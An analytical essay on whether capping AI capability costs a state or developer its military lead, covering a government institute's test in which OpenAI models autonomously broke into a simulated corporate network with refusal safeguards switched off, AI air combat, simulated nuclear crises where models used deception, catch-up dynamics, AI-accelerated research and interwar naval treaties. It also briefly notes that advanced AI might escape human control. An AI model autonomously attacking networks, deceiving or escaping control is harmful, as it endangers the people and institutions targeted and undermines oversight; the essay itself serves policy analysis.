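In hacking, there are very few obstacles to turning a better model into results, because software needs no factory and reaches its target in seconds. Researchers also have better measurements of AI's ability at hacking than of its ability at other military tasks.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test of three OpenAI models on the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. The institute spent five months building the network with help from the security firm SpecterOps (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026), and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute had left a weak route for models to find in earlier networks, but this one had none.

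GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 runs without human help, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier network, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute.

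Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the test conditions helped the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The network had automatic defences, but no security staff were watching it, so the test couldn't measure whether a model would escape notice. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended, although they had no passwords. The network was smaller than most real ones, so it had fewer ways in but also less to search. Even so, the institute regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do.

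A jump from no successes to all successes makes the two generations look further apart than they are, because a moderate improvement at each step of a long attack can turn near-certain failure into near-certain success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a smaller gap in tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 17%. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

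These results show what a force loses by being one generation behind, not what it loses by being held at human level. The institute did not compare the models with human attackers, and a skilled team might have broken into the same network given more time. OpenAI rates a model "Critical", its top category of cyber risk, if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when told only the goal. The best military hacking units can presumably do that. A cap set at their level might therefore permit both Astra models, while one set at the level of an ordinary security professional would rule them out.

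A force with capped systems would mainly fall behind against hardened military networks. It could still do a great deal of damage to ordinary companies and public services, because most targets are not well defended. The NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but Martin (2026) notes in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers used no new weaknesses. Many of them relied on cheap open models.

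An armed force would probably lose more in defence. An attacker needs only one way in, and a capped defender would miss flaws that an uncapped attacker could find. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI already favours attackers because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. But the capped defender would get some help from other people's uncapped systems. When a software maker uses a strong model to find a flaw and publishes a fix, every user can install the fix. That doesn't work for the custom software inside a weapon, which only its owner can examine.

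### Air combat

In August 2020 the US military research agency DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI pilots fought each other at close range in simulated F-16s. The winner, a program from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) reports that another finalist also beat the human pilot 5–0, often with head-on shots. US training rules forbid pilots to practise head-on gun attacks because the planes could collide, so part of the programs' advantage came from taking risks that the pilot had learned to avoid.

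Aviation Today (2020) reported that a weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event called the winner's aim "superhuman" but cautioned that the program had perfect information about both aircraft, which no pilot has in a real fight. This problem remained when DARPA moved the work into a real jet, a modified F-16 called the X-62A VISTA. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the AI received the data it needed from the opposing aircraft instead of from its own sensors. After VISTA's first dogfights with a crewed F-16 in 2023, US officials would not say which side had won. In 2024 an AI-flown F-16 carrying the Air Force secretary pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour, Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*.

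In 2026 the tests became more realistic. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that VISTA made 27 intercepts over eight flights using data from an infrared sensor pod. In July DARPA (2026) announced that an AI was flying a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet, with a pilot in the cockpit who could take over by flipping a switch. In October two uncrewed FQ-44A jets flew coordinated combat manoeuvres, according to *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026).

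Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights within visual range as already routine and combat at longer range as the next step. By November, the Swedish manufacturer Saab had begun long-range combat trials. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reports that Saab's own AI had flown the company's Gripen E fighter in these trials after millions of simulated flight hours.

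None of these announcements included a score against good human pilots, so nobody outside the programmes can say whether the AI is better than people, or by how much. James Valpiani, who ran DARPA's programme, said "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in a real war.

Even a large lead in flying skill might not help much at long range, where the side with the better radar and missiles can often shoot first. Much of the appeal of uncrewed jets also has little to do with skill. They cost less than crewed jets, don't need pilots who take years to train, and can fly missions that nobody would send a person on. Capped systems offer all of this, and the lower cost lets a force buy more jets, which is a large advantage under Lanchester's equations.

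Close-range fights are harder to assess because a cap on ability still lets the owner run the system faster. An AI with judgement no better than a good pilot's but millisecond reactions might beat any human and lose only narrowly to an uncapped rival. An AI trained only to imitate people would do worse, because it would copy their delays along with their judgement.

### Planning and intelligence

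The US Air Force has compared AI with its own officers in a series of planning experiments called DASH. In a 2025 experiment, people took about 16 minutes to draw up three possible plans for a mission. An AI tool produced ten in about eight seconds, though a general involved said not all of them would have worked. In a later round, the Air Force reported that 97% of the best tool's plans were workable, compared with 48% of the plans made by people, who took about 19 minutes. This comparison favors AI because it sets the best of several tools against people in general.

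These experiments measured speed and the avoidance of mistakes, so a plan that no human could have thought of would have scored no higher than a sound, ordinary one. The results therefore give no reason to think a capped tool would do worse. The time saved may also make little difference. If aircraft need 40 minutes to reach the target, cutting the planning from 16 minutes to a few seconds shortens the operation from 56 minutes to about 40.

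The pattern is similar in intelligence work. A 2024 Georgetown University study found that a US Army corps using AI software in exercises had about 20 people doing targeting work comparable to what took more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Much of that work is sorting through images and reports, which people do well but slowly, so a capped system would probably save nearly as many staff.

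Superhuman ability might matter more in strategy, such as predicting how an enemy government will respond to a threat, but there is little evidence either way. In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published the results of 21 simulated crises in which leading AI models played the leaders of nuclear-armed states. The models reasoned at length about each other's intentions and used deception, and at least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models only played each other, so the results don't show whether they would outwit a human government. War plans also have no verifier, so a force could not easily tell a brilliant one from a disastrous one.

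### What blunts a lead

Manufacturing capacity limits how much a better model is worth. Ukraine made about two million drones in 2024, and an army at war loses them almost as fast as it gets them. Software that makes each drone twice as effective helps, but under Lanchester's equations, a rival with three times as many drones would still win. A model can help to design a cheaper drone or a better production line, but someone still has to find the minerals and build the plant.

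Sensors and communications matter as much, because an AI can act only on the information it receives, and the enemy will try to block that information. The analyst Daniel Patt told the US Congress that Excalibur, an American guided artillery shell, at first hit about 70% of its targets in Ukraine. Within weeks, Russian jamming cut that to about 6%. A shell with better guidance might cope better with jamming, but Russia did not need better AI than America's to make the shells miss.

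Logistics and training further delay the benefit of a better system. Trucks and ships carry fuel and ammunition at the same speed whoever plans the route. Soldiers have to practise with a new system before they can rely on it, and commanders who don't trust it may ignore its advice. If a rival's lead lasts only six months, the lead or the war may end before the rival's army has learned to use the better system.

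Nuclear weapons limit what even a large lead can achieve. Suppose a country has 200 warheads, and an attacker with superhuman AI has a 99% chance of destroying or intercepting each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none gets through is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. To have a 95% chance of stopping them all, the attacker would need about a 99.97% chance of stopping each one.

In reality the outcomes would be linked, since one submarine carries many warheads and a single flaw in the command system might disable all of them. But the attacker would be risking its cities on an operation it could never have fully rehearsed. A nuclear power with capped AI could therefore lose battles abroad and still be fairly safe from invasion. Its nuclear weapons would protect it much less against theft of secrets or a slow hacking campaign, because a threat to start a nuclear war over either is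 hard to believe.

### Whether a large enough lead would be decisive

Some researchers think a big enough lead in AI would overcome all of these limits. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as the ability to get one's way across every form of power and to keep that position indefinitely. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that AI able to do research would fit decades of military progress into a few years. A country two or three years ahead could then face its rivals with weapons a generation better than theirs. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition destroyed much of Iraq's army with few losses of its own. He thinks such a lead might even let a country disable an enemy's nuclear forces before they could fire.

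If this is right, an armed force that caps its systems gives up everything, since it could not even count on its nuclear weapons. But the Gulf War is weaker evidence than it looks. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the coalition's technology did so much damage because Iraqi units made basic mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly, and that more skilful troops with the same old equipment would have lost far less. Patell and Guest doubt that a decisive advantage will be possible, because an attacker would have to reduce the expected damage from nuclear retaliation to a level it could accept.

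Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Chinese projects with a lead in AI could come to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts without demonstrating that a better model would lead to military domination. He asks which abilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. One country could have the best model for mathematics while another has more AI in its factories and vehicles. He accepts that some leads would be dangerous. Whatever the general rankings, China would have a serious advantage if it could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor repair.

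Bauschard also points out that Amodei's essay warns that advanced AI might escape human control but assumes that China's AI would obey its government. An uncapped system that its owner cannot direct is a poor weapon or a danger to both sides.

His objection leaves open whether a lead could be decisive, but it does identify which evidence is missing. The test on the simulated network provides evidence that a better model can lead to a successful break-in. Nobody has published comparable evidence for the later steps, such as keeping an alert enemy's air defences off long enough to win a battle. The limits he lists would also weaken if AI learned to run factories and build robots with little human help. A lead of a few months in software is unlikely to win a war between major powers, but a lead of several years that had already spread into industry might.

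### Whether rivals would sabotage the leader

A state with capped systems might try to hold its rivals back instead of keeping up with them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states already have the means to do this. If one country seemed close to AI that would let it dominate the others, they expect its rivals to spy on the project, then secretly sabotage it, then attack it openly, and perhaps eventually bomb its data centres. They argue that because every state would expect this response, none would try to build such AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

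Critics at RAND, an American research organisation, and elsewhere doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. Under the nuclear doctrine, a country strikes back after an obvious attack, but a saboteur would have to act beforehand, at a point no one has defined, using uncertain intelligence about a rival's computer program. A project could spread its work over many sites or advance through better methods that satellites cannot see. Sabotage might also delay the project by only a few months, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. Governments might therefore hesitate until it was too late.

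Patell and Guest note that experts disagree widely about how likely such attacks are, with Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who rate them most likely. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that China might move against Taiwan, or against American AI projects, if it thought the United States was close to human-level general AI.

A capped state could not rely on hacking to sabotage an uncapped project for long, because the project's defences would probably improve along with its models. Missiles would still work, but at a much higher risk. However, if rivals can see that a state's systems are capped, they have less reason to attack it first. Promises alone reassure them less. As Patell and Guest explain, a government that plans to use overwhelming power has every reason to appear peaceful until it has that power, and even a sincere one may change its mind later.

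### Whether rules on human judgement already act as a cap

Some armed forces already limit their AI in another way, by requiring human oversight. The 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every shot. The directive generally requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them, with exceptions that include some systems for defending bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks.

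The directive restricts what a system may decide, not its ability, so a superhuman planning tool could easily comply. But the directive can still reduce the value of a lead in ability. Suppose an officer must spend five seconds approving each target. If 60 drones arrive within a minute, the officer can approve fire against only 12 in that time, however good the software is. An uncapped system that picks its targets in a millisecond then has no speed advantage over a capped one that takes a second.

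An uncapped system's better judgement would still count if the officer approving its plans could recognise it. But an officer who rejected every plan he or she didn't understand would in effect hold the system near human level, so going well beyond that level would mean approving some plans on trust. Under pressure, approval can become a formality. The magazine *+972* reported in 2024 that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person that a targeting system called Lavender had marked for attack, though the Israeli military disputed the account.

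Such rules also might not survive a major war. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, cites James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did the same. Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare." An army that saw its enemy's drones firing without waiting for approval would be under strong pressure to let its own do the same. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had already shown that, even in peacetime, it strongly opposed a supplier imposing such a limit.

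## How quickly rivals overtake a developer that stops at the cap

A developer that stops while it is ahead keeps its lead for some time. How long depends partly on how its rivals have been making progress. A rival that relies on its own research continues at the same pace, but one that has mostly been copying the leader slows down as it runs out of things to copy.

### Catching a leader that has stopped

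In a study of agreements to pause AI development, the economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a race between one leader and one follower. The follower's own research adds a fixed amount of ability, a, every month. The follower also learns from the leader's work, which Gan calls diffusion, and this closes a fixed fraction, δ, of the remaining gap every month. If the gap is G, the follower advances at a speed of a + δG. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly that speed:

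dG/dt = −(a + δG).

Each small piece of the gap, dG, takes dG/(a + δG) months to close. Adding up those times from the starting gap, G₀, down to zero gives the *catch-up time*, which is how long the follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped:

T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader halts.

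In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind, meaning that the leader was at the follower's present level six months ago. If the follower had been keeping pace with the leader and held that speed after the leader stopped, it would catch up in six months. But diffusion fades as the gap closes, so catching up takes longer by a factor of (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u, where u is the initial ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from other sources. Catching up takes 12 months if u is about 3.9, which means that diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress at first.

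Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower slows as it closes the gap. If one unit of ability is a month of the leader's earlier progress, the follower starts 6 units behind and at first gains 1 unit a month, about 0.8 from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. After six months it is still about 1.9 units behind, and its speed has fallen to 0.45 units a month. Closing the remaining gap takes another six months.

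The 12 months and the six-month lag are both assumptions. Gan takes them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed AI scenarios. The example puts the lag at four to eight months. Nobody has measured how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader, but the formula gives the share needed for these figures to be consistent. That share is 94% with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag.

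Gan also runs a fuller version in which progress speeds up as AI helps with research. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace. In this version, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

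A model with a single leader fits two countries better than it fits one company that stops alone, because the company's rivals can keep learning from whoever leads next. If that lets them keep progressing at their old speed, they catch up in six months and overtake the company without slowing down.

### How slowly a leader can go and stay ahead

A leader that slows down instead of stopping may never lose its lead. If the leader advances at speed ν and the follower's own research advances at speed a, the gap G changes at a rate of ν − a − δG and settles toward (ν − a)/δ. The follower never overtakes as long as ν is at least a.

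In the six-month example, if the leader halves its speed, its lead shrinks from 6 units and levels off at about 2.2. If it later stopped completely, the follower would catch up in only about 7 months. A leader that drops to a tenth of its old speed advances more slowly than the follower does through its own research, and loses its lead after about 16 months.

The follower in Gan's fuller version does little research of its own. At the same level of ability, it would advance at about 13% of the leader's full speed. The leader can therefore stay ahead by putting 0.86% of its computing power into making models more capable, down from 50% at full speed. If the leader puts in only 0.5%, the follower passes it after about 20 months.

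A developer that stops at its cap makes no further progress, so any follower that does some research of its own will eventually pass it. A temporary halt sets a developer back less. In one of Gan's runs, the leader halts for 36 months and the follower overtakes it, but less than four months after restarting, the leader becomes the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It recovers because its computing power kept growing during the halt, while the follower slowed down once it had nobody left to copy. A developer that had let its research team go, or whose rivals could copy each other, couldn't count on recovering like this.

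### How far ahead the leaders are

Most measured leads are somewhat shorter than six months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first scored at least as well as each open-weight model on a combined index of tests to when the open-weight model became available to download. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, K3 was 95, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind.

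Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

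Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are, since developers can train on the questions, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Raschka points out that the leading companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

According to Amodei, Anthropic was several months ahead of the other leading companies before it held back Mythos. If two developers are level when one stops, the other moves ahead immediately.

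Suppose a developer stops with a three-month lead over its only serious rival. If diffusion supplies 80% of the rival's progress, as in the earlier example, the rival needs six months to catch up. But a smaller gap may leave the rival less to learn from. If diffusion instead closes the same fraction of the gap each month as in that example, the rival must already be doing most of its own research to keep pace, and it catches up in a little under four months.

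These grace periods apply only if the cap is at or above the developer's current level. In mathematics, a developer that adopted a human-level cap would be behind from the first day.

The newsletter Interconnects describes open-weight models as in "a state of perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. A developer that stopped at the cap would no longer add such tasks. Once an open-weight model reached the cap, customers could download an equivalent of the developer's product and run it themselves.

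### What rivals learn from a leader's answers

Followers learn from published research, from staff who change jobs, and from the leader's products. The most direct method is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions, throws out the bad answers, and trains its own model to imitate the rest.

Training a weaker model on examples prepared with a stronger one can work much better than training it by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek compared the two methods in January 2025, using copies of an open-weight model with 32 billion weights. One copy, trained by large-scale reinforcement learning, solved 47% of the problems in an American mathematics competition. Another, trained on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared using its much larger R1 model, solved 72.6%.

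People disagree about how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distilling American models. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek's researchers later denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data included some AI-written text. The American think tank IFP proposes countering distillation to extend the US lead, along with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines.

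The timing of releases suggests that distillation is only part of the explanation. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the model it matched on Raschka's measure. That is very little time to train a large model from scratch, so Moonshot had presumably done most of the work before anyone outside Anthropic could copy Fable 5.1. But a follower can also distil earlier models, or use a new model's answers in the last stage of training, so the dates don't show how much Moonshot gained from distillation.

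A capped leader stays ahead longer when its rivals can copy less. In the six-month example, if the leader halved diffusion on the day it stopped, the follower would need about 16 months to catch up instead of 12. With no diffusion, it would need about 29. However, the surest way to prevent distillation is to keep the model off the market, and a company that sells access to its models can't do that for long.

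### When AI does the research

The simple formula holds the follower's research speed constant, which becomes less realistic as AI does more of the research. If each model helps to build a better one sooner, progress compounds, and a developer that stops gives up a rising rate of improvement as well as the ability it would have reached. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system being able to design and develop its own successor without human help, a point the company had not reached.

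Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's research AI was doing. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the estimates, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude at least collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

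Anthropic got these figures by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorting them into types. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work AI did. Anthropic was therefore using its own product to assess that product's work. The figures also measure a share of tasks, which doesn't show how much faster the research went.

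For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

The estimate is very uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the tests are analysed, and that including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

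Independent tests had shown no recent acceleration as of August 2026, according to IFP. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, but that was when developers were turning to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, well before AI led much of the research. The disagreement may arise because outsiders can test only released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public record alone is consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

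*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Models improve partly because companies use more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If each accounts for half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double.

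Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery depends on the square root of the labour, and tripling it takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty in the earlier steps, she estimates a range of four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic staff informally reported a similar figure of about twelve times. Cotra thinks the effect could grow quickly, and that on a simple extrapolation superintelligence would arrive within a year.

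In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) expects rapid AI progress but doubts that AI self-improvement will be strong enough to cause runaway acceleration. He argues that good ideas are getting harder to find and that maintaining the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, so developers may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

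Suppose each unit of progress makes AI enough better at research to produce r further units. Each initial unit then leads to a total of 1 + r + r² + … units, which equals 1/(1 − r) if r is less than 1 and grows without limit otherwise. A loop that is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself has an r of 0.1 to 0.2, so it adds only 11 to 25% to progress from other causes.

Naam argued in September, before METR published its report, that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's estimate weakens that argument but has less effect on his point about diminishing returns, because if Cotra is right, a roughly tenfold increase in researchers' effective speed has only doubled the pace. Naam also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be wrong too.

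*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that progress can become infinitely fast only if the time needed for each round of AI improving AI shrinks rapidly toward zero. This is hard to achieve because training runs and experiments take time. But even without it, growth can still be faster than exponential, and a capped developer would have no way to match that.

A cap at human level might also stop a developer just before the period of fastest progress. In Gan's fuller version, a leader at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of the distance takes about 15 months and the second half only 3. This acceleration is an assumption, but if it is roughly right, a rival that had just passed the cap could soon be far beyond it.

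The capped developer falls steadily behind even with a loop as weak as Naam's. An uncapped rival that passes it and continues at a constant pace is five years of progress ahead after five years. A weak loop that adds 11 to 25% raises the lead to between 5.6 and 6.3 years of progress. If the rival's pace doubles every year instead, it gains 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 years of progress at its original speed.

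## What the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 show about limits on quality

A developer or state that stops at a cap falls behind only if its rivals continue. If they all stop at the same level, each loses much less by stopping. The major naval powers tried something like this between 1922 and 1936. They limited how many warships each country could have, and they also set *qualitative limits*, which restrict how capable each weapon may be. A capability cap on AI would also be a qualitative limit.

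### Why the powers limited each ship

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning expensive new fleets of capital ships (battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers). The ships were also getting bigger. Britain's largest warship, *Hood*, weighed 41,200 tons, and that October Britain ordered four battlecruisers of about 48,000 tons each. A bigger ship could carry bigger guns and thicker armour, so each new design made older ships less useful, and a country's fleet could be out of date soon after the country had paid for it.

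The treaty that the three powers signed with France and Italy in Washington in February 1922 limited both total tonnage and the size of each ship. A limit on tonnage alone would still have let a country use its allowance for fewer, larger ships, and a limit on size alone would have let a rich country build as many ships as it liked.

The negotiators knew that equal tonnage did not mean equal strength. Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018) explains that the American plan would have left each of the three largest navies with one battleship of the newest kind. Japan insisted on keeping a second, *Mutsu*, which it had just completed. In return, the United States finished two more of these battleships, and Britain got permission to build two.

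### The limits

*Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) prints the full treaty, under which no new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a bore of more than 16 inches. The United States and Britain could each replace their old capital ships with up to 525,000 tons of new ones, Japan with 315,000, and France and Italy with 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, none of the five could start a new capital ship for ten years. Britain could keep *Hood*, which was over the size limit, because the treaty listed it by name.

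The signatories also agreed not to build oversized ships for other countries. They limited guns on aircraft carriers to 8 inches so that no country could add a flight deck to a battleship and classify it as a carrier.

The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (1930) and the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1936), both signed in London, later changed the limits. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, reproduces both treaties.

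| Type of ship | Washington, 1922 | London, 1930 | Second London, 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns; national totals | Halt on new ships extended through 1936, except for France and Italy | 35,000 tons, 14-inch guns; no totals |
| Aircraft carriers | 27,000 tons (two per country could reach 33,000), 8-inch guns; national totals | 6.1-inch guns on carriers of 10,000 tons or less | 23,000 tons, 6.1-inch guns; no totals |
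| Cruisers | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns; no totals | Totals for the US, Britain and Japan; at most 18, 15 and 12 heavy cruisers respectively | No new heavy cruisers before 1943; new light cruisers up to 8,000 tons |
| Submarines | No limits | 2,000 tons, 5.1-inch guns, with a few exceptions; 52,700 tons each for the US, Britain and Japan | 2,000 tons, 5.1-inch guns; no totals |

Cruisers were smaller warships for patrol and scouting, and a heavy cruiser was one with guns above 6.1 inches.

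By 1936 the limits on each country's total tonnage had ended, because Japan would no longer accept a smaller share than Britain and the United States. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation, called the lack of any cut in total tonnage regrettable but unavoidable (*Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, 1936). Limits on each ship were easier to agree on, presumably because they were the same for every country, but Japan did not sign those either.

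### How competition moved to other ships

The Washington conference set no total for cruisers because Britain said it needed 70 of them to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted it to have. A race to build cruisers began at once. Major Jon Hoffman, who taught history at the US Naval Academy, wrote in 1991 that by 1927 Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction, against 155,000 tons for the United States. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) quotes the historian Sadao Asada, who found that Japan meant its heavy cruisers to substitute for battleships.

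The 1930 treaty added limits on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines but exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less. Japan then designed torpedo boats to fit the exemption and gave them so many weapons that one, *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934.

The treaties also moved money into aircraft carriers, which countries could still build, within limits, while new battleships were forbidden. The United States converted two unfinished battlecruisers, which it would otherwise have had to scrap, into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Hoffman argues that these two ships, forerunners of the carriers that won the Pacific war, existed only because of the treaty. At the time, the US Navy's leaders ranked new carriers last among their budget requests.

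Nobody planned that result. A cap on general-purpose AI models could likewise push money into specialised systems or large teams of capped copies. Regulators could not assume that these would be less dangerous than the models they had capped.

### How the limit became the standard size

The cruiser limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns was based on Britain's Hawkins class, which was unusually large for its time. That soon became the normal size for a cruiser. According to *Washington Naval Treaty*, an encyclopedia article, it was also the smallest size any navy was willing to build. A navy with 7,000-ton cruisers would have had to send them against 10,000-ton ones. In the 1930 treaty, the United States declared plans for 15 heavy cruisers totalling 150,000 tons, or 10,000 tons each.

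A designer who must not exceed a limit also needs a margin for error. The first American cruiser built under the treaty, *Pensacola*, came out about 900 tons under the limit because the designers were so careful with weight. AI developers would need a much larger margin. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, points out that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it.

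If developers behaved as the navies did, they would all build up to the cap in every field where it applied. A cap set high enough to spare products already on sale could then become a common target for developers still below it.

### Ships that weighed more than their owners declared

A floating ship displaces its own weight of water, so navies call a ship's weight its displacement. This weight changes as the ship burns fuel and uses up stores, so the powers had to agree on when to measure it. American ships needed a lot of fuel to cross the Pacific, and the United States did not want that fuel to count against them. "Standard displacement" therefore included the crew, ammunition and provisions but not the fuel, although, as Naval Gazing points out, no ship was ever in that condition.

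The treaties did not provide for inspectors. Under the Washington treaty, each power told the others when it began a new capital ship or carrier, and gave the ship's standard displacement, length, width and draught (how deep the hull sits in the water). Under the 1936 treaty, countries had to send much more detail, including the engine power and the number of guns, at least four months before starting work on most types of warship.

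Foreign naval officers could check much of this for themselves. A battleship stood in a shipyard for years, and anyone with a good photograph could count its guns and estimate its length. But nobody could put it on a scale. They had to estimate its weight in tons from its dimensions in feet:

displacement = length × width × draught × C / 35.

C is the fraction of a box of those dimensions that the underwater hull would fill, and 35 is the number of cubic feet of seawater in a ton.

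The Japanese cruiser *Mogami* shows how a navy could exploit this. Japan declared it at 8,500 tons. The Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942), an American identification sheet, gives a waterline length of 630 feet, a width of 59.75 feet and a draught of 14.75 feet. A ship of 8,500 tons with those dimensions has a C of about 0.54, which is plausible for a fast cruiser, so nothing in the figures looks wrong.

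Hoffman estimates that Japan understated the displacement of its new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons. If *Mogami* really weighed 11,500 tons, with the same length, width and C, it would have sat about 20 feet deep, roughly five feet deeper than declared. But it could carry 2,400 tons of fuel, which did not count toward its declared displacement. That much fuel would have lowered a ship of the declared weight by about four feet, so someone who saw *Mogami* floating low in a harbour could not easily tell whether it was overweight or had just filled its tanks. Even in 1942, American intelligence could only estimate its weight, at 14,000 tons, and by then Japan had rebuilt the ship.

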